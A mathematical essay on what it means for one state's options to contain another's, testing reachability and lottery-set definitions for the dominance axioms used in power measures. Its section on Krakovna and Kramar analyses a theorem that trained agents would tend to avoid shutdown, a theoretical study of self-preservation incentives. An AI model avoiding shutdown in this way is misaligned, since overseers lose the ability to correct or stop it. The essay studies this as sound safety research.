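# Defining when one state's available futures contain another's

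## States, policies and the dominance axiom

In decision theory, welfare economics and the study of artificial agents, a dominance axiom requires a measure of power or freedom to score one situation at least as high as another if it offers everything the other offers. This requirement is hard to dispute when each situation comes with a list of options. But an agent that acts over many steps, and whose actions have uncertain effects, has no such list. We have to define what counts as an option before we can tell whether one situation's options include another's, and there are several rival definitions.

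### A model with three states

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state.

A robot in a house can be in one of three states: the hall, the garden or the cellar. The hall's left door leads to the garden and its right door leads to the cellar. Each door locks behind the robot, so it then stays where it is permanently, whatever action it takes.

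A policy is a rule saying which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random. "Take the left door" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in the hall". A reward function R attaches a number to every state and stands for a goal. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward by the factor γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a state s under a policy is then the expected discounted total

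V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

and the optimal value V*(s) is the highest that any policy achieves from s. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use essentially this set-up, though they restrict attention to policies without randomness, which always include a best one for any given reward function.

Suppose the garden has reward 1, the other two states have reward 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot already in the garden collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot in the hall can reach the garden in one step, so the hall's optimal value is 9. The cellar's optimal value is 0.

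If the doors are faulty, the left door leads to the garden with probability 0.8 and the right door with probability 0.3, and each otherwise leads to the cellar. The left door is then worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and the right door 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so the hall's optimal value falls to 7.2.

Each policy in the hall also produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. If the outcome is the room where the robot ends up, the probability of reaching the garden fully describes the lottery. That probability is 1 for one door and 0 for the other when the doors are sound, and 0.8 and 0.3 when they are faulty. A robot that picks its door at random can reach any probability in between, so a fair coin toss between the faulty doors gives 0.55. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the original lotteries. Here it is the interval from 0 to 1 for sound doors and from 0.3 to 0.8 for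 faulty ones. With three possible outcomes, the set of all lotteries would be a triangle, and the hull would be a region inside it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs, but the same reasoning applies. Since an agent may randomise, the set of lotteries open to it contains every mixture of its members.

### The axiom and its origins

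A state's option set contains the futures that a given definition counts as open to the agent from that state. The dominance axiom has two forms.

- Weak form: if the option set of s contains that of s′, then s has at least as much power as s′.
- Strict form: if the option set of s contains that of s′ and something more besides, then s has more power than s′.

Any measure that satisfies the weak form of the axiom must assign equal power to two states with identical option sets, because each set contains the other.

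Economists developed both forms, before their use for artificial agents, to compare opportunity sets, which are sets of options from which a person will pick one. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who regard a set as at least as good as each of its subsets, and showed that under suitable conditions they behave as if unsure of their own future tastes. For example, someone who might want fish tomorrow has a reason today to choose a menu that includes it. In the later literature on freedom of choice, the weak form is called monotonicity. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call it uncontroversial and expect every sensible ranking of freedom to satisfy it.

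The strict form has been harder to defend. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms that look mild. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they rank relative to each other. Together with transitivity, these axioms allow only one ranking, by number of options. For example, take {a, b} and {c, d}. The single options a and c are equal, so adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. The single options b and d are also equal, so adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} equals {c, d}, and the same steps work for sets of any size. Counting satisfies the strict form because a set that properly contains another has more members.

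Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle naive. Amartya Sen raised the best-known objection, which Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) report in their survey, *Ranking Sets of Objects*. A man who wants to walk home from the office has more effective freedom if he may only walk than if he may only hop on one leg, so single options are not all equal. By the same reasoning, permission to hop adds nothing to permission to walk, which counts against the strict form. The objection's force depends on whose preferences matter. Measures of power for artificial agents usually try to cover a wide range of goals, including goals the agent does not have, and hopping may well serve one of those goals best. The objection still holds for an option that no goal in the range favours.

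The axiom is in current use. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) examines the softmax rule, a common model of imperfect choice. Under this rule, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βq), where q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. One of the paper's axioms requires that improving an option never lowers the value of having the choice. This implies menu monotonicity, which means that a menu of actions is worth at least as much as any part of it.

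A small case with β = 1 shows that the plain average breaks the axiom. A menu with one action of value 2 is worth 2. If a second action of value 0 is added, the softmax agent takes the better action only 88% of the time, so its expected value drops to about 1.76, and the extra option has made it worse off. Pitis's axioms lead instead to the "soft" value, log(e² + e⁰), which is about 2.13. The difference of 0.37 is the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how spread out it is, and Pitis interprets it as the extra value of being the one who chooses.

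*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a condition related to the strict form to score how much power a human has. The score must rise strictly whenever any one of the person's possible goals becomes easier to attain and the rest stay as they were. This comparison is made goal by goal, so it needs no separate notion of containment. Pitis does need one, but doesn't have to define it separately, because a menu is a list of actions, and one menu contains another if it includes all of the other's actions.

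### Ranking is not scoring

Containment ranks some pairs of states but not others, which makes it a partial order. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Each can do things the other cannot, so neither one's options contain the other's.

A numerical score can compare any two states, even when neither state's option set contains the other's. Oberman calls a map from option sets to numbers a scalarization if it never gives a set a smaller number than any of its subsets. One example is Turner and colleagues' POWER, which averages a state's optimal value over many reward functions. Apart from ties, scalarizations can disagree about how to rank two sets only when neither contains the other.

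In the house with faulty doors, for example, the hall offers any probability of reaching the garden from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose a porch offers 0.5 to 0.9 and a landing offers 0.4 to 0.7. The hall's interval contains the landing's, so every scalarization scores the hall at least as high as the landing. The hall's and porch's intervals overlap, but neither contains the other. A score equal to the interval's width ranks the hall higher, 0.5 to 0.4, while a score equal to the highest available probability ranks the porch higher, 0.9 to 0.8. Both scores satisfy the weak axiom, so the axiom does not determine which of the two ranks higher.

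We can't realistically expect a better definition of containment to fill every gap in the ranking. Tarsney proves that any ranking of situations that agents with randomly drawn goals would tend to follow must leave some pairs unranked. A definition that leaves the agent's goals open will therefore be incomplete, and the remaining question is how incomplete it can be and still be useful.

### The blank in the axiom

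For an MDP, the dominance axiom is incomplete until "contains" is defined, and reasonable definitions give different results even for the house with sound doors. If options are lotteries over the room where the robot ends up, the hall contains the garden, because the probability of ending in the garden can be anything from 0 to 1 from the hall and can only be 1 from the garden. If options are whole histories of discounted time spent in each state (the visit distributions that Turner and colleagues and Oberman use), the hall does not contain the garden, because a robot that starts in the hall has to spend its first step there. The values of 9 and 10 reflect the same delay. Which definition someone prefers depends on whether they care only where the robot finishes or also about time along the way.

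A bad definition of containment can fail in three ways. First, it may never apply, in which case the axiom can't rule out even a foolish measure of power. Tarsney defines power by containment of lotteries, and concedes that a real agent will rarely if ever face options that this relation ranks, since most choices involve giving something up.

Defining a state's options as the states the robot can reach from it may also make nearly all states equal. In a house where the robot can always walk back to any room, every state eventually leads to every other, so all states have the same options. The weak form of the dominance axiom then requires every measure of power to be constant across the house. This is worse than imposing no constraint, because it rules out sensible measures along with foolish ones.

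The third danger is a wrong ranking. For example, a lift might have a single button that sends the robot to the garden or the cellar with equal probability. More rooms are reachable from the lift than from the garden, so under the same definition the strict form assigns the lift more power. But a robot in the lift has no choice, and if it wants to be in the garden, it is worse off than a robot already there.

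Four tests guard against these failures and against two subtler ones.

1. Does the definition rank some pairs of distinct states? It should put at least some states strictly above others in environments of ordinary complexity, or the axiom has nothing to work on.

2. Does it rank them correctly? Containment ought to be an advantage whatever the agent wants, so the optimal value in the containing state should be at least as high for every goal under consideration. Oberman notes that containment of visit distributions is equivalent to this condition when the goals are all the possible discounted reward functions.

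3. Does the ranking survive small changes in probabilities? People estimate the probabilities in a model from limited data, and a ranking that depends on their being exactly right is of little practical use. If the left door of the sound house fails once in a thousand tries, the hall's best chance of the garden is 0.999, and the garden's certain lottery is no longer among the hall's options.

4. Does it survive a redescription of the same environment? How finely a modeller divides the world into states is partly a matter of convenience, and power should not depend on it.

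The last test needs care because it is not always obvious whether two descriptions concern the same environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can roam but never leave, and where it does only trivial things such as counting sheep. On a definition that compares the shapes of option sets, a large enough Dreamland offers more than the rest of the world does. One can accept that result or hold that Dreamland's states are so alike that they should count as one. The second response requires the model to mark which states are the same outcome.

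Near-duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven replies of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the one distinct reply about 9%. With β = 1, the soft value includes a premium for choice of log 11 (about 2.4), compared with log 2 (about 0.7) for a menu of two replies. Menu monotonicity still holds, and the measure satisfies the axiom even though it adds value for nine extra paraphrases that hardly anyone would count as new options.

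## Sets of reachable states

A natural candidate for a state's option set is the set of states the agent can reach from it. When actions have random effects, "can reach" has at least three meanings. All of them are defined using p(s, t), the highest probability, over all policies, that an agent starting in s enters t at some point after its first action.

- Positive-probability set: all states t with p(s, t) > 0.
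- Probability-1 set: all states t with p(s, t) = 1.
- Reach probabilities: the whole list of numbers p(s, t), with one entry for each t. On this definition s contains s′ if p(s, t) is at least p(s′, t) for every t.

Researchers use all three. Turner and colleagues define the states reachable after an action as those the agent enters with positive probability. In work on verifying computer systems, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats reachability with positive probability and reachability with probability 1 ("almost-sure" reachability) as separate problems.

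The full list appears in work on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want an agent to do its task without needless disruption, so they penalise it for losing access to states. They compare the agent's current state s with a baseline s′, such as the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average shortfall over all n states t:

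d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(p(s′, t) − p(s, t), 0).

The penalty is zero when s matches or exceeds s′ in every entry. It uses the full list because a simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, is equally large for breaking one vase and for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues also count every state as reachable from itself without any action. A robot that walks from the hall into the locked garden then loses two of the three rooms, the hall and the cellar, and its penalty is 2/3. Since s′ always reaches itself, s can match it in every entry only if the agent can get from s to s′ with probability 1. If it can, the agent can go to s′ first and then do whatever is possible from there. Comparing the whole list therefore gives the same ranking as checking whether the agent can get from s to s′ with probability 1, and two states on separate branches cannot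 be ranked against each other. Counting only what happens after the first action, as in the definitions above, leaves more pairs comparable.

The three definitions agree when each action has only one possible result. A policy without randomness then follows a single path, which either enters t or doesn't, and choosing randomly among paths can't improve on the best one. Every p(s, t) is therefore 0 or 1, so any positive probability is 1 and the two sets are the same. Comparing the probabilities entry by entry is then equivalent to checking whether one set includes the other. In the house with sound doors, the hall has the set {garden, cellar} and the garden has {garden}, so the hall contains the garden on all three definitions. That ranking is right for goals that ignore delay, but wrong for the discounted goal under which the garden was worth 10 and the hall 9.

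### A coin and a choice

Suppose A, B and Z are rooms that the agent can never leave. A "coin state" leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each, whatever the agent does. A "choice state" lets the agent pick A or B. The lift and the hall with sound doors are such a pair. An agent trying to reach A gets there half the time from the coin state and every time from the choice state, and the same goes for B.

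In a variant of the coin state, the agent ends up in A 49.5% of the time, in B 49.5% of the time, and in Z 1% of the time.

| Definition | Coin | Coin with 1% Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-probability set | {A, B} | {A, B, Z} | {A, B} |
| Probability-1 set | empty | empty | {A, B} |
| Reach probabilities for A, B, Z | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 1, 1, 0 |

The positive-probability sets of the coin and choice states are equal, so the weak form of the dominance axiom requires the two states to have equal power. Adding the 1% chance of Z makes the coin state's set properly contain the choice state's, so the strict form gives the coin state more power. Z might be the bottom of a staircase the robot has fallen down, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching it would have the same effect. The definition ranks the pair wrongly because of a tiny change in a probability.

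The fault applies to risky states in general, because a risky state's positive-probability set includes everything that any of its possible results can lead to. For example, the holder of an unscratched lottery ticket can reach, with positive probability, everything a winner can reach, so the weak form gives the ticket holder at least as much power as the winner.

The probability-1 sets correctly rank the choice state above the coin state, with or without the chance of Z. The reach probabilities also rank the choice state above the ordinary coin state, but they don't rank it against the variant with Z. This is reasonable, since someone who wants Z for its own sake is better off with the coin.

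### Near-certainties and repeated attempts

Probability-1 sets have the opposite weakness, because they ignore every chance short of certainty. For example, suppose an agent in either of two workshops can attempt A, attempt B or give up, and that failing or giving up leads to Z. Attempts succeed 99% of the time in the good workshop and 1% of the time in the bad one. The good workshop is at least as useful for any goal about where the agent ends up, because an agent there can imitate the bad workshop by giving up on purpose most of the time. Yet both workshops have the probability-1 set {Z} and the positive-probability set {A, B, Z}, so the weak form requires equal power for the two with either kind of set. Only the reach probabilities differ. For A, B and Z, they are 0.99, 0.99 and 1 in the good workshop and 0.01, 0.01 and 1 in the bad one.

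Both kinds of set depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This is obvious for positive probability. For probability 1, *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) reduces the problem to a target and a directed graph whose points are divided into those where the agent moves and those where chance does, without using the probabilities themselves. An error in an estimated probability therefore changes neither set as long as the true value and the estimate are both strictly between 0 and 1. Changing a probability to or from 0 or 1 can change the sets. For example, if the left door fails once in a thousand tries, the garden is no longer in the hall's probability-1 set.

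It also matters whether a failed attempt is final. If failure in the bad workshop left the agent where it was, the agent could keep trying and would succeed with probability 1, after about a hundred attempts on average. All three definitions would then treat a 1% chance per attempt the same as a 99% chance.

By the same reasoning, if the agent in a finite MDP can get from every state to every other with positive probability, it can also do so with probability 1. Suppose the agent always heads for its target by a shortest possible route. From any state, it has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of arriving within n steps, where n is the number of states. The chance that it hasn't arrived after m rounds of n steps is at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. Every reach probability is therefore 1, so all states are equal under all three definitions, as in the house where the robot can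 always walk back.

Even a tiny chance of escape is enough to cause this. If the locks on the garden and cellar doors each open once in a million steps and let the robot back into the hall, every room leads to every other with probability 1. On all three definitions, a robot in the cellar then has the same options as a robot in the hall, even if it would spend its whole working life in the cellar.

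Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted version, in which reaching t after N steps counts for γ^N instead of 1. If an agent tries once per step and succeeds with probability q, the score is γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)). With γ = 0.9, the score is about 0.90 for q = 0.99, 0.08 for q = 0.01, and 0.000009 for the faulty lock. Discounting therefore keeps the differences that the other versions lose. But under their convention, a state reaches itself at once and scores 1, while reaching any other state takes at least one step and scores at most 0.9. Every state therefore has a higher score for reaching itself than any other state has for reaching it, so if containment is defined by these scores, no state's futures contain those of a different state.

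### "Reachable" in a shutdown theorem

The difference between positive probability and probability 1 affects a result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask there whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown in a situation unlike its training. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent has learned a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the new situation, one action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, where the agent collects a reward once and then stops. Other actions lead elsewhere.

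Their argument uses recurrent states. A state is recurrent if some policy, starting there, comes back with probability 1, and so comes back again and again. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to such a state under a policy that goes there and keeps returning. Suppose V is greater than 1 and the agent's learned reward function makes shutdown optimal, with a reward above zero. The shutdown reward must then be at least V times the recurrent state's reward, or the agent would do better to go to the recurrent state. (A factor of γ on both sides cancels.)

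Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal, because going to the recurrent state is now worth at least V times the old shutdown reward, while shutting down is worth only the recurrent state's old reward, which is smaller. If n recurrent states meet the condition V > 1, each reward function under which shutdown is optimal can be permuted into n different ones under which avoiding shutdown is optimal. By a counting argument over these permutations, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions compatible with training, or 90% when n = 9.

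Krakovna and Kramar draw these recurrent states from the states "reachable" from the new situation, but they don't specify whether that means reachable with probability 1 or only with positive probability. Their Proposition 1 claims that for any recurrent state in this set, a single policy both reaches it with probability 1 and keeps returning to it. The proof starts with a policy that reaches the state with probability 1, so it doesn't cover states reachable only with a lower probability. The proposition is false if those states are included. For example, if the only way to a recurrent state is an action that leads there half the time and to a dead end otherwise, no policy reaches it with probability 1.

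The shutdown result still holds, but it needs a discount rate closer to 1. The swap requires only that V > 1, regardless of how the agent reaches the recurrent state. Suppose the best policy reaches that state with probability p and then keeps returning. The agent then makes infinitely many visits with probability p, so V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, however small p is. Failed attempts can't offset this growth, because no reward is negative.

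How close to 1 the discount rate γ must be depends on p. Suppose the agent enters a recurrent state on its first step with probability p, and otherwise never enters it. If the agent can stay there once it arrives, then V = p + γp + γ²p + … = p/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 when γ > 1 − p. For p = 0.5, any γ above 0.5 is enough, but for p = 0.01, γ must be above 0.99.

At a fixed discount rate, states the agent is unlikely to reach therefore stop counting towards n. Suppose γ is 0.99 and there are ten recurrent states of this kind. If the agent can enter any of them with certainty, the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is 10/11, or about 91%. If it can enter one with certainty and each of the others with a probability of at most 0.5%, V is 100 for the first and 0.5 for the rest, and the guaranteed share falls to one half.

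This repair depends on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once. In the MDPs of Turner and colleagues, a terminal state leads back to itself forever, so its reward repeats. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 1 per step and a recurrent state, where the agent can stay, gives 0.8. The agent reaches the recurrent state with probability 0.5 and otherwise lands in a separate dead end with no reward. Shutdown has the higher expected reward per step both before the two rewards are swapped (1 versus 0.4) and after (0.8 versus 0.5). The discount rate doesn't change this ordering, because it scales every figure by the same factor. The swap argument therefore fails when rewards repeat and the agent has only a positive probability of reaching the recurrent state.

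The theorem also uses "reachable" in one of its assumptions, and a wider definition makes that assumption harder to satisfy. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. If any positive probability counts as reachable, a one-in-a-million chance of returning to a training state violates the assumption. The assumption is easy to weaken, since the proof uses it only to ensure that changing the recurrent state's reward leaves behaviour in training optimal. It would be enough to assume that the recurrent states themselves did not occur in training.

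Thorstad (2026) raises a more serious objection, unrelated to reachability. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions compatible with its training. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never met one, because training teaches it general features such as theft. In the theorem's count, "steal" and "walk away" are interchangeable in any new situation. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random draw of reward functions as a simplifying assumption. The mended theorem still shows how many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but that number can be read as a probability only if the random draw is realistic.

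### Single targets and sets of targets

Reach probabilities did better than either kind of set in the examples so far, but they can also rank states wrongly. Suppose state X offers two lotteries, one giving A or Z and the other giving B or Z, while state Y offers only one, giving A or B. Each outcome in a lottery has probability 1/2. The table shows the best chance of reaching each goal.

| Goal | X | Y |
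|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| B or Z | 1 | 0.5 |

The list of reach probabilities covers only the first three rows. X's probability is at least as high as Y's in each of them, so X has more power under the strict form of the axiom. But an agent equally happy in A or B is certain to succeed from Y and has only an even chance from X. The list doesn't show this because each entry is a maximum under its own policy and omits where the agent goes when it misses that target. An agent that misses goes to Z if it started from X, and to the other acceptable room if it started from Y.

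One remedy is to add a row for every set of states. Verification researchers already work with sets of target states. For example, *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) includes one in its definition of an MDP and maximises the probability of reaching any state in it. X and Y are unranked when compared on all six rows, which is correct because each is better for some goals.

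### Power over goals that are sets of states

Heitzig and Potham build a measure of human power on goals of this kind. A goal g is a set of states, and a person attains it by entering any of them. The person's capability C_g(s) is 1 if s is in g. It is 0 if s is a final state outside g. Otherwise it is

C_g(s) = γ · E[C_g(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the expectation uses a model of how the person acts when pursuing g and of how everyone else, including the AI system, behaves. Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success under predicted behaviour, whereas p(s, t) assumes the best possible policy. The positive-probability set still has a place in the measure, because one of the axioms makes capability zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.

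Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Among the axioms behind this formula, I2 adds continuity to the requirement that power rise strictly with each capability, so a very small chance of a new outcome can change the score only slightly. Axiom I5, "reliability preference", requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, capabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 must score higher than 0.4 and 0.6. The exponent ζ must therefore be greater than 1, because with ζ = 1 both pairs would have the same total.

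Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. If the goals are {A} and {B} and we ignore the discount for a single step, the choice state scores log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit and the coin state scores log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit. A state that always leads to A scores 0. They defend the symmetry between 1 and −1 by treating chance, or "nature", as a rival that decides everything in the coin state, just as the person does in the choice state. Adding {Z} to the goals and giving the coin state a 1% chance of Z lowers its score from −1 to about −1.03. Under the positive-probability definition, the same change lifted the coin state above the choice state.

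The negative score comes from a simplification. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to at least one goal, which keeps power from falling below zero. If being in the coin state and being in the choice state also count as goals, the choice state still scores higher, at log₂ 3 (about 1.58) compared with log₂ 1.5 (about 0.58) for the coin state.

The result for X and Y depends on which goals are on the list. With the goals {A}, {B} and {Z}, X scores about −0.42 and Y scores −1. If {A, B} replaces {Z}, X still scores about −0.42 but Y rises to 0.58. The axioms allow either ranking, since neither state is better for every goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poorly chosen list can distort the measure, for instance by including many variations of one goal and few of another.

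Because the measure relies on predicted behaviour, it can also violate the weak form of the dominance axiom when options are reachable states, even though it respects dominance between lists of capabilities. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks from a menu of k outcomes by the softmax rule, where each outcome is a goal and the person's precision is β. Power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is roughly six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. By their formula, a menu of six then scores 1.09 bits, while a menu of twenty that includes those six scores 0.65, because the person makes more mistakes. They regard this as a strength, since an AI system that maximises the measure won't overwhelm people with options.

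Goals that are sets of states allow only success or failure, but most people's goals come in degrees. This further limit remains even for a person who never makes mistakes. Let W offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A or Z with probability 1/2 each. W does at least as well as Y for every set of rooms. It equals Y's 0.5 for the goal A, achieves the goals B and "A or B" with certainty, and is strictly better for the other three goals in the table. If the person acts optimally, W's score is therefore never below Y's, whichever sets are on the list.

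If someone values A at 1, B at 0.5 and Z at 0, both of W's options are worth 0.5 to them, while Y is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. So a state can match another on every yes-or-no goal and still be worse for a graded one. To rule this out, we have to compare whole sets of achievable probability distributions, as in Oberman's equivalence for visit distributions.

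## Sets of achievable lotteries

If an environment always ends in some final outcome, we can define a state's option set as all the lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about from that state. One state's option set then contains another's if the agent can bring about every lottery from the first state that it can from the second.

This definition leaves W and Y unranked, although W is at least as good as Y for every yes-or-no goal. W's two lotteries are B for certain and an even chance of A or Z. Any mixture of them gives A and Z the same probability, so an agent in W cannot get Y's even chance of A or B. An agent in Y cannot get either of W's lotteries.

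### Inclusion and interiority

Tarsney works out this definition for decision trees. A tree branches at choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and at chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every choice node, so each strategy produces one lottery over outcomes. The option set L(t) of a tree t is the set of lotteries its strategies can produce. An MDP that always stops within a fixed number of steps unrolls into a tree of this kind. Delay affects the option set only if the outcomes are defined to include it.

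Tarsney defines two ways in which a tree t can offer more power than a tree t′.

- Inclusion: L(t) contains L(t′), and has at least one further lottery.
- Interiority: L(t′) lies in the interior of L(t). That is, we can shift a little probability between outcomes in any lottery in L(t′), in any direction, and the result is still in L(t).

In the house with faulty doors, the landing's interval of garden probabilities (0.4 to 0.7) lies in the interior of the hall's (0.3 to 0.8). If the landing's interval were 0.4 to 0.8, the hall would still have more power by inclusion, but not by interiority, because both intervals would end at 0.8.

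### Containment and best expected utility

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers weighted by the lottery's probabilities. For a set of lotteries S, let h_S(u) be the highest expected utility of any lottery in S. If S and T are both convex (they contain all mixtures of their members) and closed (they contain their own edges), then:

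S contains T if and only if h_S(u) ≥ h_T(u) for every utility function u.

The option set of a finite tree is convex and closed because it is the convex hull of the finitely many lotteries the agent can get without randomising.

Half of the proof is immediate. If S contains T, the best lottery in T is also in S, so an agent choosing from S does at least as well. For the other half, if S does not contain T, we can build a utility function for which an agent does better choosing from T.

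1. Take a lottery l that is in T but not in S. Let m be the lottery in S closest to l, treating probabilities as coordinates and measuring distance in a straight line.
2. Let the utility of each outcome be its probability under l minus its probability under m.
3. With these utilities, no lottery x in S beats m. If one did, mixing a little of x into m would give a lottery closer to l. That lottery would also be in S, because S is convex, and m would not be the closest after all.
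4. The expected utility of l exceeds that of m by the squared distance between them, which is positive. So l beats everything in S.

The third and fourth steps together are the separating-hyperplane argument. In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, the utility function corresponds to a straight line through m with all of S on one side and l on the other. With more outcomes, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of higher dimension.

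For W and Y, the construction gives the earlier graded goal, for which Y was worth 0.75 and W 0.5. Y's lottery over A, B and Z is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the closest lottery that W offers is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Their difference, (1/4, 0, −1/4), gives the utilities of A, B and Z. Doubling these utilities and adding 1/2 to each doesn't change which lotteries are better, and gives A the value 1, B 0.5 and Z 0.

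*Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) cites the equivalence as a standard fact of convex geometry, where h_S is called the support function of S. The equivalence settles the second of the four tests for the dominance axiom. When goals concern only the final outcome, one state's lottery set contains another's exactly when the first state is at least as good for every goal.

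David Blackwell proved a closely related theorem in 1951 about experiments, meaning signals that a person sees before acting. Suppose a person doesn't know which of several facts is true. Each way of responding to a signal produces a probability of each action given each fact. One signal is at least as useful as another for every decision problem and every prior belief exactly when, for every finite list of actions, its set of feasible action probabilities contains the other's. The modern proof in the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) applies the separating hyperplane theorem to these sets, as we did to sets of lotteries.

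Containment is an advantage in both settings because it allows imitation. For example, a person with a test that is right 90% of the time can imitate one that is right 70% of the time by reporting the opposite of its result in a random quarter of cases (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). But the better signal may not help with every problem. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, someone guesses which of two equally likely facts is true. One reading from an instrument that is right 75% of the time gives a 75% chance of a correct guess. A second independent reading leaves that chance at 75%, because the readings cancel out when they disagree. The second reading would help someone who could also decline to guess, since two readings that agree are right 90% of the time.

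### Why the agent must be able to randomise

An agent that cannot randomise can achieve only two lotteries in the choice state, A for certain and B for certain. Neither is the coin state's even chance of A or B, so the choice state does not contain the coin state. Yet no agent with a utility function over outcomes is worse off in the choice state, since the better of A and B is worth at least as much as their average. The equivalence fails here because its third step mixes two lotteries, and the set {A for certain, B for certain} lacks their mixtures. If the agent can toss its own coin, it can achieve every mixture of A and B in the choice state, which then contains the coin state.

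Whether an agent can randomise makes little difference to how we rank states, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its parts and so never exceeds the best of them. We can therefore compare the convex hulls of two sets even for an agent that never randomises, and the comparison still shows which state is better for every goal. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, base their theory of menus on the condition that a person is indifferent to gaining the option of randomising over the lotteries on a menu, which they consider a weak requirement. A parent who would rather toss a coin between two children than favour either one violates this condition, unless the description of the outcome includes how the parent chose.

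An agent that acts repeatedly can pick a complete strategy at random at the start, or it can randomise separately at each choice. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) extends Blackwell's argument to such agents, and its proof uses the first method to show that the set of achievable distributions is convex. Kuhn's theorem, from game theory, shows that the second method gives the same set. The two methods are also equivalent in a decision tree, where the agent always knows the path that led to its current node.

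### More than the best chance of each event

An event is a set of outcomes, such as "A or Z". Comparing states by the best achievable probability of each event is the same as comparing them on all yes-or-no goals. This can rank states wrongly, as it does with W and Y. It can also miss a difference between two states when one contains the other.

Suppose one control panel has three buttons, which give these lotteries over A, B and Z:

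(2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3).

Each lottery on the first panel is the previous one with its probabilities shifted one place to the right. A second panel has six buttons, one for each order of the numbers 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the triangle of all lotteries, the mixtures available from the first panel form a smaller triangle, which lies inside the hexagon formed by the mixtures from the second.

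On either panel, the best chance of reaching a given room is 2/3, and the best chance of reaching one of two given rooms is 1, because some button never leads to the third. The panels therefore tie on every event, but not on every graded goal.

| Utilities of A, B, Z | Best value, three buttons | Best value, six buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
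| 1, 1/2, 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

An agent that likes room A most and Z second wants the lottery (2/3, 0, 1/3), which only the six-button panel has. If A is worth 1 to this agent, Z is worth v and B is worth 0, the six-button panel gives an expected value of (2 + v)/3. The three-button panel gives the larger of 2/3 and (1 + 2v)/3. The difference is the smaller of v/3 and (1 − v)/3. It is zero for yes-or-no goals, where v is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1/6 at v = 1/2.

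Different convex sets of lotteries can share the same event probabilities only when there are three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, a convex set is an interval, and the best chances of the two outcomes fix its ends. The hexagon is the largest set with the limits above, since it contains every lottery that gives no room more than 2/3.

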